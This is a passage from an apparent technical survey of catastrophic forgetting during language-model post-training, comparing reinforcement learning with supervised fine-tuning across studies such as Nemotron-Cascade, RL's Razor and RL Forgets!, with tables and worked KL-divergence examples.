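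Instruction tuning on the legal data damaged different abilities in different model families. Llama models lost up to 29.4% on tests in other languages, while Gemma models lost almost nothing there. On knowledge and skills, Gemma models lost 11.3% and Llama models lost 4.3%, while Qwen models stayed stable. Model size had no consistent effect. Ordinary tests can miss such losses. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a general-knowledge test but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests.

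The average of 12.7% is not comparable with Harmon and colleagues' figures, because Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift in behaviour as forgetting. The largest changes they report include a 39.3% fall in verbosity for Gemma and a 54.9% fall in its tendency to attempt tasks with missing information. Neither change shows a loss of knowledge, and some users, such as lawyers, might prefer the shorter answers.

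### Scores between stages

Developers rarely publish scores from between training stages. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports them for three models that NVIDIA built from Qwen3 base models. After supervised fine-tuning, each model went through five stages of reinforcement learning, one domain at a time. The results below are for the 8-billion-weight reasoning model and form a performance matrix with an extra first row.

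| After training on | Human preferences (ArenaHard) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| Human preferences | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Exact instructions | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
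| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

Backward transfer over the five reinforcement-learning stages is only −0.5 points. All of the loss is in human preferences, where the final score was 4.1 points below the score just after that stage. The other three earlier domains ended slightly higher. AIME 2024, a second mathematics test, ended 1.4 points lower, so we shouldn't read much into changes of that size.

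The final row does not show the largest loss. Training on human preferences cut the score for following exact instructions by 20.8 points, and by 20.7 and 13.6 points in the other two models, before the next stage more than restored it. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to training prompts that resembled the test prompts and to a scoring program that rewarded qualities people like, which can conflict with obeying a word limit exactly. Conversely, in early experiments, rewarding only obedience to instructions made the responses worse by human standards, because a badly written summary of the right length still earned full marks. French warned about this combination of similar inputs and different correct outputs in small networks.

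Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because a model trains on its own responses, so it keeps practising old behaviour that still earns a reward. Their results don't test this, since they did not run the same sequence with supervised fine-tuning. To keep the domains apart, they also removed mathematics and programming prompts from the human-preference stage and trained on general domains before specialised ones. When they reversed the order of the human-preference and instruction stages, the results were much worse.

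The losses are small partly because of what Wang and colleagues measured. They attribute many of the differences between stages to noise and to the choice of checkpoint, and a developer who chooses checkpoints by their benchmark scores will tend to pick ones that forgot little on those benchmarks. They penalised responses that mixed languages but published no tests in languages other than English. They report tool-use scores only for the final models.

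A successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), again orders its stages to limit interference between domains, but treats the best order as dependent on the model. A later stage recovers scores that fell during specialised training.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Harmon and colleagues saw similar patterns from both and did not separate them. Their closest comparison is between two models built from Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, lost 5.4 points and gained 10.3. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning lost 6.0 and gained 10.0.

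In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning, using the same questions in mathematics, science and tool use. They repeated this with dozens of settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. As performance on the new task improved, the benchmark scores hardly moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

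Shenfeld and colleagues tie forgetting to how far the model's outputs move on the new task. They measure this with the KL divergence, averaged over the new task's prompts:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln( π₀(y) / π(y) )

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after training. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. A model initially gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so it might change the probabilities to 0.7425, 0.2475 and 0.01. Supervised training on examples that always use B might change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the divergence is 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second.

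To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to respond to an image of an even digit with any even digit, and to an image of an odd digit with any odd digit. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. They then calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training method matters less than the answers the model learns to give.

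A further experiment on the science questions tested which feature of reinforcement learning keeps the outputs close to the original model's. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A model trained on both right and wrong answers from outside sources forgot roughly as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own responses rather than from learning to avoid wrong answers.

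These results conflict less with Harmon and colleagues' than they seem to. Shenfeld and colleagues held the questions and the amount of new learning constant, which nobody can do when comparing released models. They also found that supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning, which may be why fine-tuning on its outputs did so little harm. But R1 and its student are different models, and R1's answers may not be close to the student's own.

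Thede and colleagues' results for DPO are harder to explain, because DPO learns from fixed responses yet caused little forgetting. One possible reason is that its loss function compares the model with its starting point, which discourages large changes. Thede and colleagues also did not compare the methods at equal amounts of learning, so DPO may have caused less forgetting because the models learned less from it.

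The divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in larger language models. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' own language-model runs. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. More divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six points, so neither result is secure. The divergence is also a single number for the whole model, so it can't predict which abilities will get worse.

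Two theoretical papers support part of the argument under narrow assumptions. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that, for a simple linear classifier, training on correct examples can still cause forgetting, because the model also fits their style, which shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning barely disturbs old behaviour that is well separated from the new. However, the paper assumes a training target that already includes the old behaviour, so some of the protection follows from that assumption.

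### Reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier studies had underestimated forgetting in reinforcement learning by using tasks that were all alike or already familiar to the models. They chose five recent tasks on which Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, began with low scores: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. GRPO and GSPO in the table are reinforcement-learning methods that score several answers to the same question against each other. I calculated backward transfer from the two averages.

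| Method | Average just after learning | Average at the end | Backward transfer | Average change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 | −14.6 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 | −6.4 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 | −8.6 |

Reinforcement learning still caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict, but a drop of 14 to 18 points is substantial. Some individual scores rose even though the averages fell. GRPO raised the model's score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, from 56.9% to 65.1%, while its score on RealWorldQA, a test about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

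Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far the outputs move on the old tasks, and that movement on the new task is a good substitute only if the tasks are similar. They prove that the average reward on an old task changes by at most

B √(HD/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. The limit is loose for long responses. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and responses can have 1,000 tokens, it rules nothing out unless D is below 0.002. It does explain how Shenfeld and colleagues' measure could work well on some pairs of tasks and fail on others.

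### Why laboratory sequences lose more

The gap between released models and laboratory sequences is wider when gains are counted along with losses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 8.2 points in Harmon and colleagues' item-level count but gained 11.0, so its net score rose. Backward transfer, which already combines gains and losses, was −28.1 for supervised fine-tuning in Luo and colleagues' sequence.

Much of the gap comes from which abilities researchers test. Laboratory studies usually test what the model learned a stage or two earlier, while audits of released models test what it learned in pre-training. Luo and colleagues measured both in the same models. With each of the three methods, scores on the newly learned tasks fell by about twice as many points as scores on the general benchmarks, even though the general abilities had been through all five stages of training and most of the new tasks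 had been through fewer. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding on early exposure, although the models also had large recent gains to lose on the new tasks.

Differences in answer format add to the losses measured in laboratory experiments. Navigation was the only one of Luo and colleagues' tasks that required a list of directions. The model scored 20.8% on it before any training and 15.3% after GRPO training on the whole sequence. Forgetting what it had learned should not leave a model worse than it began, so the later tasks probably taught it to answer in another form or otherwise interfered with an ability it already had.

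Developers can also prevent or repair losses in ways that a fixed laboratory sequence doesn't allow. They can reorder stages, change a reward, add a stage to restore a fallen score, or decline to release a model that has lost too much. Broad training data may help too. OpenThinker3 and the Nemotron model started from the same instruction-tuned model, but OpenThinker3 lost 8.4 points after training on several domains, while the Nemotron model lost 17.7 after training on code alone. However, some of the Nemotron model's loss came from format, and when Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with general instructions, forgetting did not consistently decrease.

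A company that adapts a released model to its own documents usually lacks the original training data and can't rearrange the earlier training stages. Thede and colleagues' experiments come closest to this case, and in them instruction tuning did considerable damage even though half of the training examples were general.
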